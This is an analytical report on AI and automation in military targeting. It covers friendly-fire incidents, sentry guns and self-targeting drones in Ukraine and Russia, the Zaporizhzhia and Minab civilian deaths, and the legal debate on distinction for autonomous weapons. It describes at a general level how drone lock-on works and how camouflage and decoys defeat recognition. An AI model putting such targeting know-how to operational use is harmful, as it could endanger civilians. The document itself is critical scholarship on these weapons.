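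That wording, and early rumours about a ground-based system such as the Patriot, suggested a repeat of 2003. Within two days, however, TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter jet was responsible, based on three people familiar with the first accounts. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* describes a single pilot who may have launched three missiles while responding to Iranian drones.

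Unverified video appears to show F/A-18 and F-15E jets close together in a clear sky (Newdick, 2026, *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*). A pilot that close should have been able to see what he was shooting at. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick he had no idea how anyone could make such a mistake, unless perhaps a ground controller had directed the pilot to the wrong aircraft and "he's seen what he wanted to see". Kuwaiti forces were tense because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in the country the day before. Nobody has established publicly whether the F-15Es had their IFF switched on.

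If the reports are right, a human pilot made this mistake three times in good visibility, and the decision to fire was not automated. New Lines Magazine linked the incident to the dangers of AI in its headline, though it acknowledged that the cause might not be known soon. A machine error could still have contributed, because a controller could have relied on a wrongly labelled track.

No official explanation appears to have followed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a briefing for Congress updated on 5 October, still cites only Central Command's March statement.

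On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary military assessment reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). It is not known whether a missile hit the jet, and a full investigation is under way. Cunningham (2026) reports for the news site Human Events that the Pentagon now uses "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire" for all such attacks. The phrase would cover a misunderstood order as well as a mistake in recognition, although it may suggest the latter.

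### Recognition, communication, training and command

The better-documented cases combine several kinds of failure, and each kind needs a different remedy.

| Kind of failure | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 (Hawley's later account) | *Gettysburg*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing and recognition | Software labels a jet as a missile | Interference creates a false track | Crew take a jet for a missile while radar cover is poor |
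| Communication | No friendly reply; weak links to other units | Order to get ready has an unintended effect | Faulty IFF and data link; cease-fire calls have no effect |
| Training | Crew have learned to trust the software | Director does not know or forgets the launch mode | Ship and strike group have had little practice together |
| Command | Automatic protocol in a sky full of friends | Standby used as a safeguard in automatic mode | Plan not shared with all units; captain decides to fire |

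A perfect classifier would probably have saved the Tornado, and one that rejected false tracks would have saved the F/A-18. A perfect classifier might also have saved the jet in the Red Sea, if it had received enough radar data and the captain had believed it. Better communication could also have prevented these losses. In each case somebody on the same side already knew that the aircraft was friendly, but the information did not reach the people who were about to fire. The carrier's crew, for example, were expecting their own jets to land.

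Friendly-fire accidents are therefore an imperfect guide to the danger civilians face. An air force can reduce friendly fire by repairing a transponder, adding a data link or reserving a corridor for its own aircraft. Better communication within an army would do much less to protect civilians, because no network records whether each person in a market street is a civilian or a combatant.

The failures also affected one another, so assigning each a percentage of the blame is misleading. On the *Gettysburg*, either a working IFF display or operators who knew the display was broken could have prevented the attack. The standby arrangement in Iraq was a response to the first accident, and without that arrangement the director would not have had to give the order that caused the second launch.

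### Why inquiries can't supply error rates

An inquiry can establish that a certain failure is possible and how it happened. Its findings can be useful well beyond one accident, as when the Navy learned that the IFF fault on the *Gettysburg* affected other ships. But even for establishing how a failure happened, the evidence has limits. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the Patriot incidents, and the Navy blacked out parts of its report.

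Knowing the outcome can also distort investigators' judgement. An Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight bias. Unlike the director that night, the board knew which of the many signals had mattered.

Inquiries begin only after an accident, so they can't show how often such failures happen. More than 30 American warships took part in sustained combat during the Red Sea campaign, and some presumably had the same IFF fault on nights when their crews correctly held fire, but no one investigated those nights. Estimating how much a faulty IFF system raises the risk would also require records of successes and near misses, and the near misses with Patriots in 1991 are known only from anecdotes.

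The number of errors is open to interpretation. The *Gettysburg* targeted three friendly jets, fired at two and shot down one. The pilot responsible for the three losses over Kuwait may have acted three times on one mistaken belief. If so, counting the losses as three independent errors would exaggerate how often pilots make mistakes.

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion, so the units shot down no more friendly aircraft, though their software was no better at recognising them. Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles, but Hawley points out that getting permission would often have taken too long to stop one.

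## Sentry guns and strike drones in use

In 2003, the US Army's Patriot units stopped shooting down friendly aircraft once they needed permission to fire. Robotic sentry guns also depend on a restriction, but theirs is on where they are used. A sentry gun is a turret that automatically detects and tracks people and may be able to shoot them. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models: the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and the Israeli Sentry Tech.

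South Korea developed its two guns for possible use in the Demilitarized Zone, the buffer strip along its border with the North. The 1953 armistice bans weapons there, so the army never installed the guns. It tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq and later retired it. The Super aEgis II reportedly guards air bases and other important sites in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Israel's army used the Sentry Tech along the border of the Gaza Strip.

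### What the guns detect

All three guns combine ordinary and infrared cameras. DODAAM advertises that its Super aEgis II can detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres away at night. The software mainly detects patterns of heat and movement, which are the same for a soldier and a farmer.

Reportedly, the SGR-A1 could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, and the Super aEgis II could sense explosives under a person's outer clothing. Boulanin and Verbruggen took both claims from press and reference articles and give no error rates. Even a perfect detector of raised arms would miss a man too badly wounded to lift them. DODAAM was also working on software to tell friend from foe by the features of a uniform.

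### How an empty zone stands in for recognition

A gun that raises an alert for every person it detects has a recall of 100 per cent and, counting only people, a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, therefore equals the share of intruders among the people it detects. If barriers keep most other people out of a border strip, so that nine in ten who enter are infiltrators, nine in ten alerts are right. If the same gun watches the fence of an air base, where one person in fifty is an intruder and the rest are guards, mechanics and passers-by, only 2 per cent of alerts are right.

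The restriction has to cover everything the camera can see. A camera with a 3-kilometre range that turns through 180 degrees covers about 14 square kilometres. An owner who can't close off that much land has to limit the gun to a narrower sector or a shorter range.

The operator also has more time on open ground. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour takes 36 minutes to cover 3 kilometres. When the SGR-A1 or the Sentry Tech detected someone, an operator took over, spoke to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to fire after seeing the reaction. A reply can reveal what an image can't, such as that the person is lost or wants to defect. Each SGR-A1 needed at least two people, an operator and a commander.

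DODAAM originally designed the Super aEgis II to detect targets and fire on them by itself. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, prospective buyers feared it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added a choice of three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password and fire the gun manually. In another, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. DODAAM says all its customers chose the mode with the password.

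That statement comes from the manufacturer, and customers could presumably change the setting. If it is accurate, the guns' service record cannot show how well they would choose targets alone, because people decided on every shot. Whether the unsupervised mode would be lawful in an empty zone is disputed.

### Restricting the kind of target

Other weapons search a wider area but look for something distinctive. Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives on its target, searches for the signals of radar installations. Two later versions, the Harop and the Harpy NG, can work alone or with an operator. Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the independent mode seemed to be reserved for attacks on air defences. Against armoured vehicles, an operator watches the video and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact. This division makes sense because a radar can be found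 by its transmissions, while a vehicle has to be picked out from its background.

A vehicle's type does not always show whether it is a military target. In April 2016 Azerbaijan used the Harop, reportedly with an operator in control, to hit six Armenian military targets, including a bus full of volunteers. The British Brimstone missile, which can search an area for armoured vehicles, reportedly recognises buses from their radar image and rejects them. A rule like Brimstone's protects ordinary bus passengers, but it would also have spared this bus, which was a target because of who was inside.

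### Locking on and choosing in Ukraine

The front in Ukraine has no empty zone and no single distinctive kind of target. Soldiers hide in woods and towns, and both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. This jamming has been a strong reason to automate drones, because one that can finish its attack alone does not need the link. The term "AI-guided" can describe weapons that differ in how much they have to recognise.

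| Weapon | Who or what picks the target | What the onboard software has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot, by video | Help keep the drone steady, if anything |
| Drone with lock-on | The pilot, before the final approach | Follow the chosen object |
| Self-targeting drone | Software, within limits that people set | Find and classify objects, then follow one |
| Weapon sent to coordinates | Planners, before launch | Reach a point on the map |

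Lock-on is also called terminal or last-mile guidance. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), from an American think tank, describes two Ukrainian systems that work in roughly this way:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches the video for a target.
2. The pilot confirms the target and switches on the lock.
3. One algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another steers.
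4. If jamming cuts the link, the drone continues. With some systems, a pilot who still has a link can adjust the aim slightly.

The homing system on Russia's ordinary Molniya drones follows a moving object that contrasts with its surroundings, without classifying it, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. Such a system would follow a tractor as readily as a tank, so the pilot has to recognise the target before homing begins.

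Clutter can still cause tracking errors. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. The same error among people could shift a drone's lock from a fighter to a bystander.

Lock-on also fixes the decision to strike early. If a drone flies the last 300 metres at 100 kilometres an hour without a link, the pilot cannot call it off for about 11 seconds, even if the targeted soldier raises his hands in surrender.

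### Claimed hit rates

The best-known figures for lock-on and related guidance come from CSIS, which states that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The study does not give the number of flights behind these percentages or compare drones with and without the software on the same missions.

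The size of the gain depends on the pilot's skill. CSIS describes it as three to four times, although its own ranges allow for 3.5 to 8 times. The same study gives a rate of 30 to 50 per cent for highly skilled pilots without the software. For them, a rise to between 70 and 80 per cent would be a gain of only 1.4 to 2.7 times. If the best units received the new modules first, their skill would account for some of the apparent gain.

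CSIS adds that units often need only one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than separate evidence, since a 12 per cent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 per cent rate means between one and two. The standard for success is also fairly loose. Soldiers expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius", and such a strike may damage a tank without destroying it.

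A large gain is still plausible. Portable jammers typically protect a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone that locks on from further away can fly through the jamming. Video delays of two to three seconds also make it hard for a human pilot to hit a moving target. A truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour covers 44 to 67 metres in that time.

These are problems of steering and communication, so solving them does not show that software can recognise a target. Solving them also makes the pilot's mistakes more dangerous. If 5 in every 100 attacks are aimed at the wrong object, raising the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent increases the number of those that succeed from fewer than one to almost four, on average.

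The Institute for the Study of War quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who was less positive about the technology in 2025. He had tested such drones for almost two years and called it "raw". He said it worked reasonably on fixed-wing drones, but that the small quadcopters used near the front had trouble following moving targets and their cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. CSIS, by contrast, reported an average recognition range of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

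Cameras may explain most of the difference. Suppose a cheap camera produces an image 640 pixels wide and covers an angle of 90 degrees. At 500 metres the image spans a kilometre, and a vehicle 7 metres long is between four and five pixels wide. A camera with a narrower view would show the vehicle larger but less of its surroundings. A quoted range therefore means little unless the source also specifies the camera, the target and the weather.

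Guidance has presumably improved since then. In September 2026 Ukraine's defence ministry and Brave1, a state-backed defence technology cluster, held a large trial of drones with automatic terminal guidance against moving ground targets (Centre for Journalistic Investigations, *Defence Ministry and Brave1 test drones with AI guidance*, 2026). The ministry wants to buy the most effective systems quickly. A trial like this could give a much better estimate of the hit rate than interviews can, because the organisers can count every launch, including the failures.

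### Camouflage, decoys and shared uniforms

Choosing a target is harder than following one, and camouflage makes it harder still. Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds and deploys partly autonomous drones. He told Air Force Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because they were all camouflaged. He thought it was effective in massive offensives, where targets are not camouflaged.

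Matviyuk's figure seems to describe recall. It is one manufacturer's estimate, given without the number of targets or a false-alarm rate. It deserves some weight because he sells such drones and has little reason to understate what they can do. It is also roughly similar to the 60 per cent that the American Maven software reportedly achieved on tanks, though the software, targets and conditions differed.

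An army on the attack has to move its vehicles, which makes them easier to find and raises the share of real targets among the objects in view. An army that stays in place can hide its vehicles and set out decoys, such as inflatable tanks. Camouflage lowers recall because more real targets are missed, and decoys lower precision because more false targets are flagged as real. The figures below are invented.

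| Situation | Real vehicles | Decoys | Real vehicles found | Decoys flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden position | 20 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Mass attack in the open | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 100% |

The same software finds twice as many vehicles in the attack as in the hidden position, and makes no mistakes, because the enemy has stopped trying to deceive it. The decoys in the hidden position do have the shape of a tank, so the software would need other evidence, such as engine heat or fresh tracks, to distinguish them from real tanks.

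CSIS is inconsistent about how well current software handles decoys and camouflage. Its summary says AI counters those that can deceive the human eye, but its chapter on target recognition lists them among the most pressing problems and says they confound both algorithms and people. The chapter also says fog, snow, darkness and dense towns reduce performance. Ukrainian companies respond by training small models on small sets of images and updating them often. This helps against known tricks on a particular part of the front, but the enemy can change those tricks before the next update.

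People are harder to sort than vehicles. According to CSIS, one Ukrainian targeting kit, ZIR, recognises infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and several kinds of military equipment, but the published list has no category for civilians on foot. The civilian car category is useful, but a car's shape does not show whether the people inside are soldiers.

Friend and foe may look the same too. The Ukrainian company DevDroid makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and track people automatically, much like the South Korean sentries. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* (2025), a company representative identified only as Vadym warns that AI may fail to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because both may be wearing the same uniform. The guns therefore have no automatic firing option. Vadym says the company could enable it but first needs more experience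 to know when it would be safe.

DODAAM's plan to identify friends by uniform would fail in this situation. The reported positions of friendly troops might help, but they would be out of date if a patrol came back early or by another route.

Matviyuk said that an operator always commands the final strike to protect civilians. Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times said the same. Ukraine's deputy defence minister, Yuriy Myronenko, told the BBC in 2025 that a human should make the final decision. But by the summer of 2026, Ukraine was also testing drones that select their own targets.

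### Counting launches without outcomes

Reports of self-targeting Russian drones date back to at least spring 2025 and mostly concern the V2U. The Institute for the Study of War relays reports that the V2U navigates by comparing the ground below with stored images, then detects, classifies and selects a target without an operator's approval. A Ukrainian specialist observed six of them with wings painted in different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another. This simple way of identifying friends works only because one side controls how all its drones look.

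Bondar judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat. She notes that captured V2U drones have a computer powerful enough to run recognition software but lack the parts an operator would need to control them, and that V2Us in flight behave as if they choose targets themselves. The hardware is much firmer evidence than the behaviour, because an observer on the ground can see that a drone turned towards a truck, but not whether it recognised the truck, followed a moving shape or was flying to a position stored in its memory.

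Manufacturers' claims need the same caution. The maker of the Lancet says it has hit fast Ukrainian sea drones, and Russian reports describe improved automatic guidance. But Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of one such attack told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a human-controlled drone's.

Much of the field evidence comes from people with an interest in how well the weapons appear to work. Manufacturers want orders, armies publish videos of successful strikes, and Ukrainian officials have reason to stress how dangerous Russian weapons are. Bondar followed more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and checked what she found in interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign experts. This method works well for finding out which systems exist and how they change, but much less well for finding out how often they fail, because soldiers may never learn what a drone that flew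 past them was meant to target.

Reports put V2U launches at 30 to 50 a day in May 2025, which would come to 11,000 to 18,000 a year if sustained. Bondar cites about 2,200 Molniya-2 launches in September 2025. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing what each drone attacked, what it should have attacked and what else was in view. Public accounts describe only a few flights in that much detail.

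In *"Found it, hit it"* (2026), a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko on how Ukraine's forces use AI, one person praises software that detects a target from a kilometre away when the user may not see it at all. This is good evidence that the software sometimes helps, but it leaves out targets that both the user and the software missed, because nobody at the screen could have noticed them.

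### The Zaporizhzhia gas station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported that software had been guiding the drone. The article describes a smaller role for the software than the headline does. According to the drone experts and Ukrainian officials Kramer cites, people had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and the software was to choose an exact target once it arrived.

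The evidence for that account varies in strength. The exiled Russian news site Meduza reviewed it in a 2026 summary of the Times article.

| Statement | Support |
|---|---|
| Drones of this kind carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers | Reporters photographed the computers in two other wrecks, and Nvidia confirmed the model |
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator | Ukrainian examination of wreckage |
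| About six drones flew together and sent no radio signals | Ukrainian account of the attack |
| The computer held images of the terrain and code for recognising targets such as propane tanks | Ukrainian officials' description of what they read |
| The drone was choosing its own target on 6 July | Inference from the points above |
| The target was a propane tank | "Most likely", according to the experts and officials |

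It isn't entirely clear which drone the data came from. Kramer and Meduza both cite officials who said the computer from the attack was unencrypted and therefore readable. The Insider, another Russian outlet, wrote in 2026 that experts had found the Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other drones. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article.

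A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars and can run many kinds of program, so finding one in a drone does not show that the drone selects targets. Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a Russian cruise missile in August 2026. The missing antenna is better evidence, because the ordinary Molniya's homing system needs an operator to pick the target first, and an operator can't do that without a link.

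Even without an antenna, the drone could have been flying to a fixed point by comparing its camera view with stored images. AIN's *Russia's autonomous long-range weapons* (2026) notes that Tomahawk cruise missiles have used this technique since the 1980s. Such a drone would also carry a camera and a computer and send no signals. Only the code for recognising propane tanks distinguishes the two explanations. If officials described that code correctly, their conclusion is reasonable, but outsiders have to rely on their description.

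The Insider reports that the drone failed to manoeuvre around a building near the gas station, so the known fault was in steering. The drone may have recognised the tanks correctly. Nothing published suggests that it mistook the student for a soldier, or that it was searching for people at all.

Better recognition would not have made this drone safe for civilians, because a gas station's propane tank is ordinarily a civilian object. Local air defence officials told the Times that Russia had been aiming at gas station pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres in its tests. A tester scoring only recognition would have counted a strike on the tank as a correct detection, even though the explosion might have killed more people.

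The drone's training may have contributed to the crash. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, told Kramer that it had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects. A program trained on simplified buildings could misjudge a real wall. A gust of wind or a damaged control surface could also have caused the crash.

Bondar told the Times that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Three months earlier she had written that Russia kept using the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or deaths that nobody had traced to a particular drone. Since "first documented" covers only recorded deaths, earlier ones may have gone unrecognised.

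Ukraine's tests are even harder to assess from outside. Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently the defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing self-targeting systems in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza adds that no one has reported deaths from those attacks. Ukrainian investigators can collect wreckage in Zaporizhzhia but not in Crimea, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that nobody died.

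In November 2026 AIN and the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, wrote that Russian drones and missiles could lock on to targets and continue after losing contact with an operator. Citing Ukrainian intelligence, they also wrote that some could search for targets and choose them. As in the Zaporizhzhia case, there is good evidence that the weapons can guide themselves, but the claim that they can choose targets relies more on one side's officials.

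### The school in Minab

In the deadliest targeting error in recent reports about military AI, the weapon itself seems to have made no recognition mistake. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing mostly children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives a death toll of at least 168, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts it above 170.

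The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the compound. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to a preliminary assessment by US Central Command, American intelligence maps still did not show the school. Sources told CNN that the command had based its coordinates on outdated material from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

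If these reports are right, the missile hit the place planners had chosen. Matviyuk, who had no inside knowledge, also thought it was "almost definitely" a strike on coordinates. The missile's accuracy made the result worse, since a less precise one might have missed the building.

AI's role earlier in the targeting process is unclear. American forces used the Maven Smart System to identify and rank targets, and hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Klare writes that the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error and told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Both accounts could be true, because software that ranks records can pass on an old mistake faster than people can check it. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the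 Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. They had received no official explanation when Air Force Times published its report.

Minab and Zaporizhzhia therefore call for different remedies. Better navigation can help a drone steer past a building, but stopping an army from aiming at gas stations takes different orders. In Minab, image recognition software might have helped by comparing recent satellite pictures with older ones, flagging the new wall, and prompting someone to look again at what stood behind it. An internet search might have been enough, since the school had its own website.

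## Legal argument: whether restricting the setting makes weak recognition acceptable

A sentry gun that cannot tell a soldier from a farmer may still make few mistakes in a closed border strip. Lawyers, governments and campaigners disagree about whether this makes it lawful for the gun to choose its own targets. Armies could use the same reasoning to justify an unsupervised drone over any area they believe is empty of civilians.

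Critics of such weapons typically argue as follows:

1. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects, and to attack only the lawful ones.
2. A person's status depends on conduct, intention and context. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier gains it by surrendering.
3. Present machines cannot judge conduct, intention and context.
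4. Weapons that select human targets by themselves therefore cannot comply with the rule.

Wood (2026) gives the fullest recent reply in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He accepts that the machines have serious limits, but argues that these limits restrict where an army may use them rather than making them unlawful everywhere.

### Whom the rule binds

Wood accepts the first step but rejects the conclusion. A rifle or hand grenade cannot distinguish between people, and the law does not require it to, because the duty to distinguish falls on the people who use it. An anti-tank weapon that sometimes mistakes a bulldozer for a tank may be lawful on an empty plain but unlawful beside a building site.

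His critics accept part of this. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper, also states that people must decide whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for it. But Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective. The ICRC thinks this rule could prohibit weapons that keep learning after activation, because their users can't predict what they will do. Wood treats predictability as a matter of degree and asks only whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission.

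The comparison with a rifle is also limited, because a rifleman chooses whom to shoot, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when or where. The ICRC concludes that commanders must make sure beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. So weak recognition still matters under Wood's reading of the law, because the less the weapon can recognise, the more its commander has to know about everyone and everything in the area.

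### A bomb or a drone

Wood illustrates his view with a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians work there among the soldiers, and the centre is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them. It would also kill three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that if the bomb is lawful, the drone is too. An attacker who has both must choose the drone, because the law requires precautions to minimise civilian deaths.

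One objection is that the bomb kills a cleaner who happens to be near the target, while the drone aims at the cleaner. Wood replies that the commander directs both weapons at the command centre. The drone is not an agent, so in law it cannot "attack" anybody.

This reply is not entirely convincing. The drone leaves the building standing and is meant to kill particular people inside, so it is hard to treat the building as its only target. If a commander ordered soldiers to shoot anyone holding something long and thin, the building's military importance would not excuse the order.

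Wood's comparison of the death tolls is harder to dispute. Even if smoke and dim corridors made the drone shoot every civilian in the building, it would kill no more of them than the bomb would. But the comparison holds only if the drone stays inside. The office building next door has a few dozen workers, and a drone that got in there could kill more than 20 civilians.

### Judging whether someone is taking part

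In a war between states, soldiers usually wear uniforms, and Wood writes that machines can already recognise these about as well as a soldier could. One of his sources is a 2020 article on autonomous weapons and distinction by Elliot Winter, whom he also lists among the writers who raise the objection about subtle cues. The two citations are compatible, because recognising a uniform is a different task from judging whether its wearer is still a lawful target. Even a recognised uniform doesn't always show which side its wearer is on, since both sides may wear the same one, as can happen in Ukraine.

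Civil wars are harder, since fighters may dress like civilians and civilians may carry weapons for protection. Wood concedes that it will be practically impossible for machines to tell them apart when nobody is fighting, but adds that people can't do it either. Under the law, forces must hold fire until a person takes a direct part in hostilities. Acting as a lookout, directing mortar fire by phone and carrying supplies to a fighting unit can all count as direct participation, and all are hard to detect. Wood suggests that a cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. It could still fire at someone pointing a weapon at friendly troops.

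Such a program would miss many fighters, but missing a fighter does not violate the rule of distinction. The difficulty is that the software must work out who a weapon is aimed at as well as detect it. A shop guard aiming at a robber could look exactly like a fighter aiming at a soldier out of uniform, and no software can tell the two apart if the image doesn't show the difference. Wood's solution is most plausible at an isolated post under attack, where the defenders know their own positions and can see who is shooting at them.

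### Surrender and wounds

Additional Protocol I protects an enemy who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". In his 2015 article *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought it could be ethical to use a weapon that cannot reliably recognise surrender if its targets have only a short time to surrender between launch and impact. A weapon that searches for hours is harder to justify, because many more people could surrender while it is in the air.

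According to Wood, the critics misunderstand what the law requires. Surrendering soldiers have to make their intention clear, such as by laying down their arms and raising their hands or by showing a white flag. A machine only has to recognise the signal, not infer the intention behind it. This is a good answer to the claim that recognising surrender is impossible in principle for machines. Wood also writes that machines can recognise these signals reliably, but the published research on surrender proposes methods without measuring their accuracy.

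The wounded often can't give any signal. The treaty protects soldiers who "should be recognised" as unable to defend themselves, and courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. The law therefore requires less of a pilot overhead, who can't hear a wounded man scream, than of an infantryman clearing a trench, who can. Wood applies the same reasoning to machines, whose duties would depend on their sensors and their distance from the fighting.

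That could reward an army for buying a drone with a poor camera. Wood says that combatants must establish an enemy's condition as far as possible, which counts against choosing a weapon that can't do so. But the explicit duty to choose the least harmful weapon, which he relies on in the command-centre example, concerns harm to civilians, with no mention of wounded soldiers.

Closing an area to civilians does not solve the recognition problem, because medics, surrendering soldiers and the wounded remain. A weapon that shoots people also creates more wounded. If it disables six soldiers without killing them, six protected people are now in view of a camera used to detect human beings. Programmers could make the weapon ignore anyone lying down, but soldiers also lie down to shoot. The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a person's status can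 change so quickly before a strike.

### Objects in empty places

The two sides are much closer on weapons that attack objects. The ICRC would allow these within limits on the type of target, area, duration and scale of use, under human supervision and only where no civilians are present. It notes that armed forces still use most autonomous weapons in roughly this way. Wood likewise warns that a weapon without limits on time and place could endanger large areas.

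Wood and the ICRC differ over how much risk to accept. Wood argues that an important enough mission can justify using a very limited weapon even where it may hit some civilians. The ICRC would keep such a weapon out of any place where civilians are present. The ICRC also worries about objects that are military only because of how someone is using them, since a lorry carrying ammunition can look the same as one carrying flour.

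Even the easiest cases are less safe than Wood suggests. He writes that anti-missile systems aim at objects that can only be hostile, but the Patriot units in Iraq and the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at friendly jets that software or crews had mistaken for missiles. The same mistake could be made with an airliner.

### An empty valley that does not stay empty

If a weapon is lawful only because no civilians are nearby, its commander needs to know how long that will remain true. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) collects scenarios that governments can use to work through such problems. The scenario below is invented.

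An enemy depot lies at the southern end of a valley 12 kilometres long. The villagers left weeks ago, and a reconnaissance flight at 05:30 finds no civilians. At 06:00 a drone begins circling over the valley, instructed to attack any armoured vehicle. At 07:00, 60 refugees from a shelled town enter at the northern end. Some walk at 4 kilometres an hour, and others ride on trailers behind tractors at 15. The drone could mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle, or strike a real one as the refugees pass it.

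| Limit | What it does here | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Duration: the drone stops after 45 minutes | It has stopped before the refugees arrive | They arrive half an hour earlier |
| Area: only the southern 4 kilometres | The tractors reach this area at 07:32 and the walkers at 09:00 | The drone is still active then |
| Target type: armoured vehicles only | People on foot do not match | A tractor does, or refugees are beside a real target |
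| Number of attacks: one, then a person must approve more | It prevents a second mistake | The first strike hits the refugees |
| Supervision: an operator watches and can stop the drone | The operator may see the refugees | Jamming cuts the link, or the camera is pointing elsewhere |

Only supervision can detect that the refugees have arrived. The other limits make a disaster less likely or less severe even if nobody notices the change, so they still work when the link is down. A shorter flight, for instance, leaves less time for the situation to change. If groups like this enter the valley at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one arrives is 7 per cent during a 45-minute flight and 33 per cent during a four-hour flight.

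Combining limits on area and time helps, though the margin can be small. A drone restricted to the southern 4 kilometres and to 90 minutes of operation would have shut down at 07:30, two minutes before the first tractor arrived.

The limit on target type matters most. Suppose the drone attacked people instead of vehicles, and there were 20 enemy soldiers in the valley, all fit to fight. Until 07:00, everyone it could find would be a lawful target. After that, three out of four people in the valley would be civilians, though the software would work as before.

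The commander could also post a lookout at the northern entrance. If the lookout reports every 10 minutes and stopping the drone takes another 5, a tractor can travel 3.75 kilometres before the drone stops. The safe distance between the lookout and the edge of the drone's area is therefore at least:

speed of arrival × (time between reports + time to stop the weapon)

The 8 kilometres in this valley are enough for tractors, but a car at 60 kilometres an hour would cover 15 kilometres in the same time.

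The ICRC reads the law as requiring the commander to allow for every reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. Refugees are foreseeable if a town nearby is under fire. If there was no such town and no warning, a court that considered only the information available at 06:00 might well clear the commander, though the refugees would be in just as much danger.

### How a weapon could tell that conditions have changed

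Engineers of self-driving cars call the stated conditions in which a system may operate its "operational design domain". For a driverless taxi, these might be certain mapped streets, speeds below a set limit and no heavy snow. The car can check many of these conditions itself by comparing its position with a map and monitoring the weather. If it leaves its domain, it can pull over and stop.

A weapon can also check its position, the time, the light and its viewing angle. It can't check the most important condition, the absence of civilians, in the same way, because software that can't distinguish civilians from fighters can't detect that civilians have arrived.

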